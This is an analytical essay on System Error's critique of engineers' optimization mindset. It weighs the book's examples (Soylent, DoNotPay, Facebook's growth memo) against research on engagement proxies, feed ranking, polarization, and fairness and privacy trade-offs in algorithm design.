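# Rob Reich's critique of the engineers' "optimization mindset" in System Error

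## What the book means by an optimization mindset

*System Error* (2021) is a book about the technology industry by three Stanford professors: the philosopher Rob Reich, the computer scientist Mehran Sahami and the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein. They argue that engineers learn to see problems as things to optimize, extend this outlook beyond technical problems to life and society in general, and then build products that impose it on billions of other people. They call this general outlook the optimization mindset.

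The book came out of a Stanford course on ethics, policy and technological change that Reich, Sahami and Weinstein designed. Sahami had worked at Google when it was still a start-up, and Weinstein had served in the Obama administration. The book, as quoted by InApps, describes Reich's role as asking "probing and uncomfortable questions". The course still runs, and *CS182*, Reich and Sahami's syllabus for winter 2025–26, lists an excerpt from the book as reading for the second meeting.

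Rob Reich, a political philosopher, is a different person from Robert Reich, the economist and former US labor secretary. Rob Reich's curriculum vitae (2026) lists a full-time leave from Stanford in 2024 and 2025 to serve as senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body for testing advanced AI. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, chose him as one of four experts to advise on an executive order about AI oversight, as Pinney reported in *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom's AI advisory group* (2026).

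### Objective functions, constraints and proxies

To optimize, in the technical sense, is to choose the option that makes a stated number as high or as low as possible. Take a shopper who wants to eat cheaply. Suppose dried lentils cost 2 dollars a kilo and contain 250 grams of protein, rice costs 1 dollar a kilo and contains 70 grams, and the shopper needs 350 grams of protein a week. With *L* kilos of lentils and *R* kilos of rice, neither of them negative, the problem is:

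minimize 2*L* + *R*, subject to 250*L* + 70*R* ≥ 350

The bill, 2*L* + *R*, is the objective function, the formula whose value an optimizer tries to raise or lower. The protein requirement is a constraint, a limit that a solution must respect even if that makes the objective worse. The cheapest answer is 1.4 kilos of lentils and no rice, for 2.80 dollars. A shopper who wants fewer lentils can add a constraint of at most one kilo, which raises the bill to about 3.43 dollars. Protein is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure, in this case a decent diet. The arithmetic is exact, but it doesn't test whether protein was the right thing to count.

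In the summer of 1947, the mathematician George Dantzig was working at the Pentagon with a desk calculator on US Air Force planning problems that had, in his word, an "astronomical" number of possible solutions. Phil Tinline's *The Cult of Optimization*, in The Ideas Letter, recounts that Dantzig had little patience with leaders who said they had considered every alternative and then went by experience. His simplex algorithm cut the search down drastically, provided somebody first wrote the goal as an objective function. Dantzig remembered that to move from military to industrial planning, one only had to "change the names of the columns and the rows". He later taught at Stanford, and the first chapter of *System Error* goes back to him to explain why computer scientists prize optimal solutions.

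### From coursework to outlook

The book's worry is that the method travels too well. In the excerpt that Time published in September 2021, the argument begins in the classroom, where courses often define the goal of an algorithm as an optimal solution to a computationally specified problem. As a description of the teaching, this is hard to dispute. The computer scientist Sam Goree says much the same in an essay of that year: instructors teach that more efficient algorithms are better, and that the machine-learning model which is most optimized has learned the most. (Students also learn the limits. In the early 1970s Richard Karp showed that a wide range of optimization problems are equally hard, with no known efficient method for any of them, so anyone who studies algorithms finds out how often the best answer is out of reach.)

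*System Error* then argues that optimization grows from a method into an outlook. After enough training, the authors write, inefficiency annoys engineers away from the computer too, and they quote a Stanford colleague who tells students that "everything in life is an optimization problem". Reich was more careful when he spoke alone in *Rebooting the System* (2021), an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). He said the mindset has its place but "often seems to become a worldview". Most of the dispute over the book depends on whether this factual claim about people is true.

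Someone who holds the worldview will then treat efficiency as good in itself. *System Error* acknowledges the temptation, since hardly anyone would choose a slower, more wasteful way of doing the same thing. Its first chapter (in Perlego's e-book edition) credits efficiency with better distribution of medicines and with new vaccines. The book criticizes people who stop asking what the efficiency is for.

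### Soylent, speed bumps and parking tickets

The book's main example is Soylent, a powder that replaces meals. Rob Rhinehart, a Silicon Valley engineer, was short of cash after a failed start-up and resented the time, money and effort that food took. He listed more than thirty nutrients that the body needs, ordered them over the internet, and in 2013 lived on the mixture for a month. He asked the public for $100,000 to start production and raised it within two hours. More than six thousand people eventually sent a total of over $750,000.

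Rhinehart minimized cost and effort, with the list of nutrients as his constraints. His first recipe lacked iron, and he had miscalculated the fiber, but he noticed these errors and corrected them. System Error also criticizes Soylent for lacking pleasure, company and cultural identity. No adjustment of the recipe would have supplied those, because they were never on the list. When a formula fails by its own standards, the engineer who wrote it has a good chance of finding the error, but no such failure alerts the engineer to a value the formula leaves out.

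The first chapter considers the objection that nobody has to drink Soylent and concedes it ("That's fine"). The book uses Soylent to illustrate a way of thinking that causes trouble when people who think that way build things that "become universal and unavoidable". The case is therefore not evidence of harm. Soylent did not replace food, and the *New York Times* restaurant critic compared it to old cereal milk thickened with floor sweepings. It is also a slightly untidy illustration, since Rhinehart had a moral reason too, whatever one thinks of his remedy. He objected that farming loads dangerous and dirty work onto an underclass.

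System Error uses everyday examples to argue against the idea that faster is better. Towns put speed bumps near schools, judges encourage jurors to take ample time before a verdict, and news organizations wait for the polls to close before they call an election. Someone who spreads misinformation efficiently also does more damage than someone who does it badly. These examples refute the view that efficiency is good in itself, but they don't refute optimization. A traffic engineer can reply that a speed bump is a cheap and effective way to keep children alive, and that anyone who minimized driving time alone had picked the wrong objective or left out a constraint. The book partly concedes this when it says "Everything depends on the goal". To get further, it needs to show that the right goals are hard to write down as formulas, or that engineers are the wrong people to choose them.

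Joshua Browder's DoNotPay fits the second complaint better than the first. As a Stanford student, Browder built an automated service that contests parking tickets. By one count that InApps repeats from the book, it had beaten more than 160,000 tickets and kept 4 million dollars out of city budgets, and Browder hoped to extend it to lawsuits and divorces at the press of a button. The defense that worked for Soylent fails here because the harms fall on people who never signed up. Reich and colleagues point out that tickets keep cars away from fire hydrants and out of spaces for disabled drivers, and that the fines pay for city services. They insist that Browder is not a bad person but lives in a world where people don't think twice about such effects.

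According to InApps, Browder responded on Twitter by asking whose goals the technology serves, a question the book also asks. He has given his own answer by calling parking tickets a "tax on the most vulnerable". *Reboot Required*, a review in the Washington Free Beacon, takes his side. It argues that the service helps citizens through an opaque and infuriating process, and that the book blames the technologist for exposing the ticket laws when it should have asked whether cities enforce them fairly. This seems right as far as it goes, since a driver who wins an appeal has persuaded an official that the ticket should not stand. The book still has a serious objection, which is that one founder's view of parking policy took effect in many cities without a vote in any of them. But that objection isn't about efficiency, since Browder did think about who gets hurt and came to a different conclusion.

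### Is there such a mindset?

The book's claim about engineers rests mostly on what Reich and his coauthors saw and heard: the colleague's maxim, the students who considered disruption a virtue, and a Silicon Valley dinner where the host wanted a state without democracy. They know this community well, and the Computer History Museum's *Rebooting Big Tech* (2021) describes an event where they admitted that Stanford's culture had contributed to the problem. But Stanford undergraduates and well-known founders are a narrow sample of the world's programmers, and the remarks a professor remembers for years tend to be extreme.

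However, some insiders recognize themselves in the phrase, so it is more than an outsider's caricature. In *Tracing the Origins of Optimizationism*, Goree describes computer scientists who treat their students as minimizers of effort per grade, tune their papers to maximize the odds of acceptance, and work out the best speed for watching YouTube videos. Goree suggests that this thinking appeals partly because it settles arguments, since anyone who questions a choice is told that it was optimal. Goree calls it an ideology but defends the mathematics as "correct beyond any doubt", treating the two as separable. A member of the forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, writes in *Don't over-optimize things* that "a lot of us have something of an optimization mindset", and warns against overdoing it.

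Goree disagrees with *System Error* about where the optimization mindset comes from. The essay traces it to nineteenth-century statisticians such as Karl Pearson, who wanted to improve human populations, and to economists who came to see the free market as an optimizing force. In Goree's account, computer science adopted the mindset because businesses and governments used computers to make decisions. Tinline, who cites *System Error* with approval, also finds this logic in economics, and adds that firms are often just following the opportunities that cheap data and sensors give them. If that history is right, a reformed computing curriculum would reach only some of the people who think this way. Tinline also cites a contrary view from the technology analyst Dan Wang, who argued in 2025 that America's elite has too many lawyers skilled at obstruction and could learn from the engineers who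 run China, though Wang concedes that those engineers sometimes manage people as if they were water in pipes.

The closest thing to a measurement of the optimization mindset is a survey by Cech (2010), in *Trained to Disengage*, which followed 245 engineering students at four American institutions from their arrival in 2003. Asked how important understanding the consequences of technology is to a successful career, the students rated it 4.39 out of 5 in their first year and 3.94 by their third. Their personal commitment to improving society also fell, and Cech attributes the declines to programs that gave ethics and policy little emphasis. This supports the book on one point, that an engineering education can change what students care about, and in the direction Reich and his coauthors fear. But the sample included only engineering students, so we can't compare them with students in other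 fields. Cech also never asked about optimization, and students can lose interest in public welfare without coming to see life as a minimization problem.

Published research gives a clearer picture of professional norms. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes a close reading of 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, covering more than 3,500 sentences, to identify the values they express. The most common was performance, which appeared in 87% of the papers according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) sampled 100 abstracts from across the discipline and listed ten recurring values, including fairness and societal implications as well as performance and efficiency. Because researchers write papers to get past reviewers, these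 studies are good evidence of what the field rewards but rather poor evidence of how its members make personal decisions. *A class for itself* (Brockmann, Drews and Torpey, 2021) is less relevant still, because it studies the industry's owners. It found that the 100 richest people in technology were more meritocratic than ordinary American Twitter users, but people can believe in meritocracy without having an optimization mindset.

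Many technologists reject the diagnosis. A summary of the museum event appeared on the programmers' site Slashdot in November 2021, under the headline *New Book Warns CS Mindset and VC Industry are Ignoring Competing Values*, and drew 116 comments. Many of them blamed someone other than engineers. Several said that managers with business degrees make the decisions. One commenter observed that food, construction and drug companies also put money before ethics, and that plenty of technology executives never studied computing. Another thought that engineers see the ethical problems but don't care, because careful engineers earn less. On the other side, one commenter had worked for a company that harvested personal data for advertising, run out of justifications, and quit. Anonymous comments on a news item can't show what the profession as a whole thinks, but the charge of indifference is a real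 rival to the book's account. An ethics course will do little for someone who knows about the harm and takes the salary anyway, so changing their behavior requires better incentives or a law.

The book can accommodate some of this. In remarks quoted by Slashdot, Weinstein locates the mindset in both computer science and the venture capital industry, which puts scale first. Including both causes makes the account more believable but harder to test, because investors who pay for growth will get it whether or not the programmers took an algorithms course, and both Soylent and DoNotPay took venture money. The best evidence for the mindset working alone is probably the month Rhinehart spent drinking his powder before he had a company, though even then he was trying to save money on groceries.

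## Measurable targets and the goals they stand for

Rhinehart could look up how much iron a body needs. Nobody can look up how much friendship a social network ought to produce, and *System Error* argues that engineers get around this by counting something else. The argument, as it appears in Time, has four steps:

1. An optimizer needs a number to raise or lower.
2. Goals such as connecting people, human flourishing and democracy have no agreed number.
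3. Engineers therefore pick something that is easy to count and use it as a proxy.
4. Raising the count can move people away from the goal.

An optimizer needs a number by definition, but the claim about goals is less clear. Reich and his coauthors write that goals such as human flourishing are not "computationally tractable". The phrase is odd, because computer scientists call a problem tractable when a computer can solve it in reasonable time, and nobody has managed to state human flourishing as a problem of that kind. Reich and his coauthors then suggest that these goals may need several metrics, or more complicated ones, or may resist straightforward quantification altogether. Those possibilities call for different remedies. If connection needs five measures where Facebook used one, engineers can add the other four, but if no set of measures is adequate, somebody has to use judgment.

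Some engineers' own explanations are good evidence that engineers pick what is easy to count. Engagement, for example, means recorded user actions such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. In 2016 YouTube researchers wrote that they trained their recommendation model on completed views rather than thumbs-up buttons or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more data on views. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes them in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

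The last step is only that raising the count *can* mislead, so one good example would prove it. How the count goes wrong matters more, and the book's phrase "bad proxy" covers only some of the ways.

Sometimes the goal itself is bad, even if it can be measured perfectly, as when a team wants people to click on as many advertisements as possible. A start-up that optimizes for a bad objective makes things worse, according to *The internet needs new systems that aren't only centered around efficiency*, Unfinished's report on a talk by Reich.

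In other cases the goal is fine but the proxy never tracked it well. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who likes a photo of a singer at the Grammys. The like could be for the singer, the awards or the dress.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. Before 2012, YouTube favored videos with a high click rate. A click was presumably a fair sign of interest at first, but once clicks decided who got an audience, clickbait thumbnails, many of them sexualized, spread across the site. YouTube then added watch time to its target. Clicks fell for a while, but in the long run more users kept coming back. Watch time can be subject to the same problem.

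### Bosworth's memo

The book's leading example of a bad proxy comes from Facebook. On June 18, 2016, Andrew Bosworth, a vice president who had helped create the news feed, posted an internal memo called "The Ugly". A day earlier, a gunman had killed Antonio Perkins, a 28-year-old Chicago man, while Perkins was streaming on Facebook Live. Bosworth wrote that connecting people might help someone find love or prevent a suicide. It might also lead to someone's death by exposing them to bullies, or help terrorists coordinate an attack. Facebook connected people anyway, he wrote, because "anything that allows us to connect more people more often is *de facto* good". He thought this justified all the company's growth work, including "questionable contact importing practices" and language that kept people searchable. The Next Web's *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in leaked 2016 memo*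 (2018) includes the full text.

Reich and his coauthors take the memo as evidence that Facebook reduced its mission to growth in the number of users. The mission they cite, to give people the power to build community and bring the world closer together, dates from 2017, a year after the memo. Facebook's earlier mission was to make the world more open and connected, and a count of connections is a much closer proxy for that goal.

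The excerpt in Time also leaves out two sentences. In almost all of its work, Bosworth wrote, the company has to "justify the metrics" and check that they don't miss something more important. He called growth "perhaps the only area where the metrics do tell the true story". So he knew that a metric can be a bad proxy, but he decided that growth wasn't one. This makes the memo a poor example of an engineer who confuses a count with a goal. It is a better example of a bad goal, or at least of a goal without constraints, because Bosworth lists possible deaths and still argues for growth.

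BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018, when Facebook was already in trouble over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy accused of taking tens of millions of users' data. Bosworth replied that he had wanted to provoke debate and that "I didn't agree with it even when I wrote it". According to the Associated Press' *Facebook exec disavows his own provocative memo*, he added that the debate had improved the company's tools. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with the memo.

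Both men had good reason to distance themselves from the memo that week, but Bosworth had presented its list of growth practices as things Facebook did. Still, the memo was a deliberate provocation that annoyed his colleagues, so it is weak evidence of what the whole company believed. Zuckerberg's statement supports the book's argument better than the memo does. "We recognize that connecting people isn't enough by itself," he said, and he pointed to the new mission.

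### How a feed gets its order

Facebook needed a new metric for its new mission, so in 2018 it began ranking its feed by what it called "meaningful social interactions." It aimed to show people more posts from friends and family and fewer from media and brands.

The machinery behind such a ranking is fairly standard, as Thorburn, Bengani and Stray explain in *How Platform Recommenders Work*. Software first removes forbidden material and narrows the rest to perhaps 500 candidates. It gives each candidate a score, sorts by score, and then adjusts the list so that one topic or author doesn't fill the screen. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum of predicted actions:

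score = *w*₁ × P(click) + *w*₂ × P(comment) + *w*₃ × P(share)

Each P is the estimated probability that this user will take that action on seeing the post, and a machine-learning model estimates it from past behavior. Each *w* is a weight, the number of points the action earns. Suppose post A is a quarrel about a school board and post B is a good recipe:

| | P(click) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score with weights 1, 5, 10 | Score with equal weights of 1 |
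|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.30 | 0.45 |
| Post B | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The quarrel ranks higher under one set of weights and the recipe under the other, although the predictions are the same. Engineers can check predictions against what users later do, but they can't learn from records of clicks and comments whether a comment is worth five clicks, because that depends on what the feed is for. Whoever chooses the weights is therefore making a value judgment, even if they think of it as tuning.

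Some companies, including LinkedIn and Google, also use data to set the weights. An algorithm finds the weights that most improve a single overriding metric, such as retention, meaning how reliably users return. The value judgment then lies in choosing that metric. Setting weights this way is also hard. Cunningham and colleagues report that it would take many large, long experiments and that the industry has no agreed method.

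Facebook set its weights by hand, and at first a reshare counted for 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 the company realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. The same change reverses the ranking of the two invented posts. If clicks and comments are weighted at 1, the quarrel outscores the recipe by 1.90 to 0.82 when shares are weighted at 30, but the recipe outscores the quarrel by 0.535 to 0.475 when they are weighted at 1.5.

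However, comments kept their high weight, and Narayanan suspects that the repair backfired too, because divisive posts reliably attract comments. In a passage about Fox News, he quotes a former social media producer who described deliberately posting divisive material to get them. A comment may well be a sign of a meaningful exchange between friends, but it stops being one when publishers write posts to collect comments. Goodhart's law applies here again, even though Facebook designed this metric to be less crude than the old one.

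### What users click on and what they say they want

How far does engagement depart from what people want? Two research teams have put this to users of X, formerly Twitter.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order. The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread), and more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about the opposing political side.

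The researchers also asked whether people wanted to be shown tweets like each one. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological one, by 0.18. So engagement was a passable proxy for what these users said they wanted, except in politics. This finding is narrower than the usual criticism of social media, though politics is also the area that most worries Reich and his coauthors.

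The later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compares X's "For You" feed with users' basic values. In September and October 2024, the team surveyed 715 American users on 19 values, including caring, tradition and societal security. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, identified which posts from followed accounts the feed was more likely to promote, and compared the promoted values with each user's own ranking. On a scale from −1 (the reverse order) to 1 (the same order), the posts of followed accounts scored 0.30 and the algorithm's promotion of them scored −0.15. The promotion score was lower for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican score was slightly positive.

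People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched Republicans' values only weakly and ran slightly against Democrats' values, probably because people reply to argue. X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If this explanation is right, the weights cause much of the mismatch between the feed and users' values, and different weights could produce a more agreeable feed from the same data. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the result when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since the likes and reposts show the opposite. The evidence on replies is also thin. The labeled data on personal engagement covered 961 actions by 149 people, and replies were only 6.8% of engagement, so the finding probably depends on fewer than a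 hundred replies. Epstein and his coauthors say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

Both studies show that engagement and stated preferences differ, but they don't settle which is closer to what people really want. Survey answers are also a proxy, and economists have traditionally trusted behavior more, because people flatter themselves in surveys. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because the new feed dropped tweets from the other party and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

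### Does ranking polarize people?

*System Error* connects Facebook's pursuit of growth with harms including polarization. Reich and Sahami still teach this connection in their course *Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change*, where they present a simulated network of 15 left-leaning and 15 right-leaning users in one lecture. The software mostly shows people articles from users whose articles they have tended to read, and it counts five cents of revenue for every article read. At the start, all 225 links between left-leaning and right-leaning users are of medium strength. After 500 simulated days, 5 still are, and 220 are weak or very weak.

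The model elegantly demonstrates sorting. Each simulated user's probability of reading each news source stays fixed throughout the simulation, so the model shows how a feed can separate people who already differ, but can't show that the feed makes them differ more.

Experiments on real users have mostly found little change in attitudes. In 2020 researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a roughly chronological feed for three months. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, with no significant effect on affective polarization (dislike of the other party's supporters). *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment with 23,377 users around that year's presidential election, which cut the content they saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They saw less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of attitude changed.

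*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports a different result on X, where Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through the algorithm. That may explain the null results at Meta. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that researchers there could not tell whether the algorithm had shaped people's views before it was switched off.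 However, affective polarization did not measurably change on X either.

These designs measure different things. Milli and Epstein's teams examined what an algorithm selects at one moment, which is the right way to test a proxy but can't reveal lasting effects. The randomized experiments can detect a change in a person's views over weeks or months, but not a change that reaches everybody at once. If politicians have become ruder because rude posts spread further, users with a chronological feed also see ruder politicians. The experiments also compared chronological feeds with Facebook's full algorithm, which already penalized some low-quality material, so they don't show what ranking by engagement alone would do.

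Current evidence supports the book's argument that engagement can lead away from what users value, but gives weaker support to its claim that the metric is to blame for polarization.

### Replies from inside the platforms

Some people who work on feeds reject the premise that companies simply maximize engagement. In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Lawfare, 2023), Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, several of whom worked at Instagram, draw on two decades of experience in and around large platforms. They point out that feeds also use surveys and the age and topic of a post, and that Instagram refuses to recommend sensationalist material however much engagement it attracts. They write that Instagram's goal is "to create user value", not to keep people on the platform as long as possible.

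This is fair as a correction of fact. Jonathan Stray, a researcher on recommender systems at Berkeley, thinks that nobody has ranked by engagement alone since about 2015. But Ravi Iyer, who spent four and a half years at Meta and was a guest alongside Stray in Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, said that the dominant terms in ranking "remain engagement". The second step of the book's argument also applies to the Lawfare reply, because user value has no agreed measure either. Instagram has to infer it from surveys, research and user activity, so it has replaced one proxy with several. That is probably an improvement, and it is the expected remedy if the goal needs more metrics.

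Others want to go further in that direction. Cunningham's paper came out of a workshop whose 18 participants, including staff from seven platforms, broadly agreed that adding measures of quality often increases retention in the long run. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising. Five of the seven platforms already surveyed users about individual posts and extended the results to everyone by predicting how each user would answer. These predictions are rough, and one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers.

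*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments with 141 and 250 people in which participants set how much weight their feeds gave to various values. The resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones. This approach takes the value judgment away from the engineers, which Reich and his coauthors would probably welcome. But Stray puts the share of users who touch such controls at 1 or 2%, so the engineers' default would still set the weights for nearly everyone.

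### The mindset or the money?

*System Error* doesn't attribute these proxies to engineers alone. Its second chapter, according to the table of contents at Barnes & Noble, is titled "The Problematic Marriage of Hackers and Venture Capitalists" and includes a section on how the optimization mindset meets corporate growth. At Google, the demand for numbers came from an investor, John Doerr, who in 1999 presented the founders with a management system built on goals that must be "measurable and verifiable". The company still used the system when Fortune reported on his book about it in 2018.

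*Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review of research, argues that companies usually choose their metrics to maximize profits. An episode at Facebook fits this explanation. In early 2021, the company used surveys to train a model that spotted posts users considered "bad for the world". The model worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. An optimization mindset can't explain why Facebook preferred the metric more closely tied to its revenue, because the company could have maximized a survey score instead.

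Another Facebook experiment is harder to explain by profit. The company removed many of the quality terms from some users' feeds. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A firm that cared only about long-run profit would give quality terms a lot of weight. Iyer told Hendrix that this is hard to argue for inside a company, because few people will accept worse metrics now for a benefit in two years. That looks like the habit the book describes, although a manager who has never written an algorithm could have the same habit because of a bonus.

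Narayanan adds a reason for targeting engagement that doesn't depend on greed or on how engineers are educated. Revenue and long-term satisfaction can't help software choose one post for one person at one moment, while engagement provides feedback on every post. A public broadcaster with no shareholders would face the same problem if it ran a feed. Business probably explains why platforms pursue growth and retention, and the need for quick feedback probably explains most of why they use clicks and comments as proxies for those goals. This leaves the optimization mindset with a smaller role than the book gives it, mainly in making the substitution feel natural to the people who carry it out.

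## Fairness, privacy and the question of who decides

Chicken farmers don't have a proxy problem. They want to produce a lot of meat quickly, they can measure that exactly, and they have succeeded. According to the excerpt in Time, a chicken once took 55 days to raise and now takes 35, and farms kill about 50 billion a year. Reich and his coauthors connect the same success to greenhouse gases, heart disease and a higher risk of pandemics. They call this a success disaster, meaning harm to other values that comes from achieving one objective. Better measurement can't prevent it, because the measurement was never wrong. (Their list of harms leaves out the suffering of the chickens, which some readers would put first. It is easy to forget a value even when looking for forgotten values.)

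Sridhar Ramaswamy, who used to run Google's advertising business, shared a stage with Reich at Unfinished and described how such a disaster can build up. "None of the individual decisions were wrong," he said, and he had made many of them himself. After ten years of those decisions, advertisements dominated the platform.

The book also describes a hypothetical car that issues its driver a ticket whenever it exceeds the speed limit, and an arrest warrant after enough tickets. Speed limits would work, but the car would watch its driver constantly and leave no room for judgment about an urgent trip. Even if nobody has a right to speed, perfect enforcement would make the law much harsher without anyone voting to change it, because lawmakers presumably set today's limits and fines knowing that police catch few offenders. An engineer could protect privacy by building a car that slows itself down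 and records nothing, but that would give the driver even less choice.

In his interview with Stanford HAI, Reich gave the example of encrypted messaging. WhatsApp and Signal scramble messages so that neither the company nor the police can read them, which favors privacy over national security and personal safety. Reich said designers could encode those other values too, and pointed to Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos for child abuse, which Apple later dropped. Compromise is technically difficult because if a company holds a key that opens messages for the police, a thief or a hostile government can steal it.

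### Writing the other values in

Technologists have a good reply to much of this, which is to add whatever the objective leaves out. Kearns and Roth, computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, develop the idea in their book *The Ethical Algorithm* and summarize the book for colleagues in *Ethical Algorithm Design*. They accept much of Reich's diagnosis. They write that a trained model will do well on its objective, but that we can be confident of little else about it. It can treat minorities badly without anyone intending it, because a small group contributes little to the average error. If the model can't fit both a minority and a larger group well, it will fit the larger one.

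Their remedy is to define the neglected value precisely and make it a constraint. In Brookings' *The Ethical Algorithm* (2020), a public conversation, Kearns takes the example of a lender whose model sometimes rejects people who would have repaid. The lender can ask for:

the smallest overall error, subject to |*r*₁ − *r*₂| ≤ *k*

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the shares of creditworthy applicants that the model rejects in the minority and the majority, and *k* is the largest gap the lender will tolerate, perhaps 1 percentage point or 25. Kearns calls *k* a knob. A smaller *k* usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, and trying every value traces a Pareto frontier, the set of models that can't be made fairer without losing accuracy or more accurate without losing fairness. Blumenstock (2020) draws such frontiers between a private objective, such as profit, and a public one, such as welfare,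 and uses online content recommendation as one of the test cases.

The degree of privacy can also be adjusted. Differential privacy is a guarantee that the result of a computation would be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data went into it. An old survey trick shows how this can work. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have cheated on their taxes, and each of them tosses a coin in secret. Those who get heads tell the truth, while those who get tails toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A cheat then says yes with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4, so a yes proves little about anyone. But if 400 people say yes, the researcher can subtract the 250 yeses expected from chance alone, double the remaining 150, and estimate that 300 people cheated. More randomness would protect each person better but make the estimate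 less accurate. Kearns and Roth call the choice between privacy and accuracy "a policy decision that has no universal answer".

Fairness and accuracy do not always conflict. Roth told the Brookings audience about a health-care product that was supposed to find the patients in greatest need but instead predicted their medical costs, because those were the data available. Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care, so the product underestimated their needs. Better data would make it both fairer and more accurate, though Kearns added that somebody would have to pay for that data. The problem here was a bad proxy, so the case is not an example of a success disaster.

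A value can be included in the formula and still count for little. Stanford Magazine's *Whose Web Is It Anyway?* (2022) repeats the book's story of the Ford Pinto, a car that had to cost less than $2,000 and weigh no more than 2,000 pounds. It tended to burst into flames when hit from behind, and Ford is supposed to have calculated that lawsuits would cost less than the repair. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz has disputed that account. If it is true, Ford's objective function did include the victims, but only as the cost of lawsuits.

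So the technical reply works against the charge that optimization must ignore other values, but somebody still has to decide how much of one value to give up for another. Roth agrees. He said in Penn Engineering's *The Science of Designing Ethical Algorithms* (2024) that trading off the legitimate goals of different people "is not something that has a technical solution". But he and Kearns would dispute the order of work. Kearns wants engineers to try to fix the technology before anyone waits for harm and turns to the courts.

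### A risk score that is fair by one standard

The reply is harder to defend when two constraints both deserve to be called fair. Suppose a court uses a score that labels defendants as high or low risk. In each of two groups, 60% of the defendants labeled high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labeled low risk.

| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 75, of whom 45 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
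| Low score | 25, of whom 5 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| All who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high score | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders with a low score | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The score is calibrated, meaning that a given score indicates the same risk of reoffending in both groups, so a judge has no reason to interpret it differently for each group. But among people who will never reoffend, those in group A are about four times as likely to get a high score as those in group B.

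Nobody made a programming mistake. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that connects these numbers:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high score, and FNR is the share of reoffenders who get a low score. PPV is the share of high scorers who reoffend, and *p* is the share of the group that reoffends (its base rate). The FPR is 1 × 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.60 for group A and 3/7 × 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.14 for group B. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their FPRs and FNRs can't both match.

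The court could make the two groups' rates match by ignoring the high scores of 18 people in group A, picked at random, and flagging 27 low scorers in group B. It would then flag about 45% of non-reoffenders and 68% of reoffenders in each group. But a flagged person would have a 60% chance of reoffending in group A and only a 39% chance in group B. The court would also be treating 27 people as dangerous because of their group, despite their low scores.

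Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result. They considered three conditions: calibration, equal average scores across groups among people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups among people who don't. All three can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the groups have the same base rate of reoffending. Even approximate versions of the conditions can hold together only if one of those exceptions is approximately true. The proof doesn't depend on who or what produces the score, so returning the decision to human judges would not remove the trade-off.

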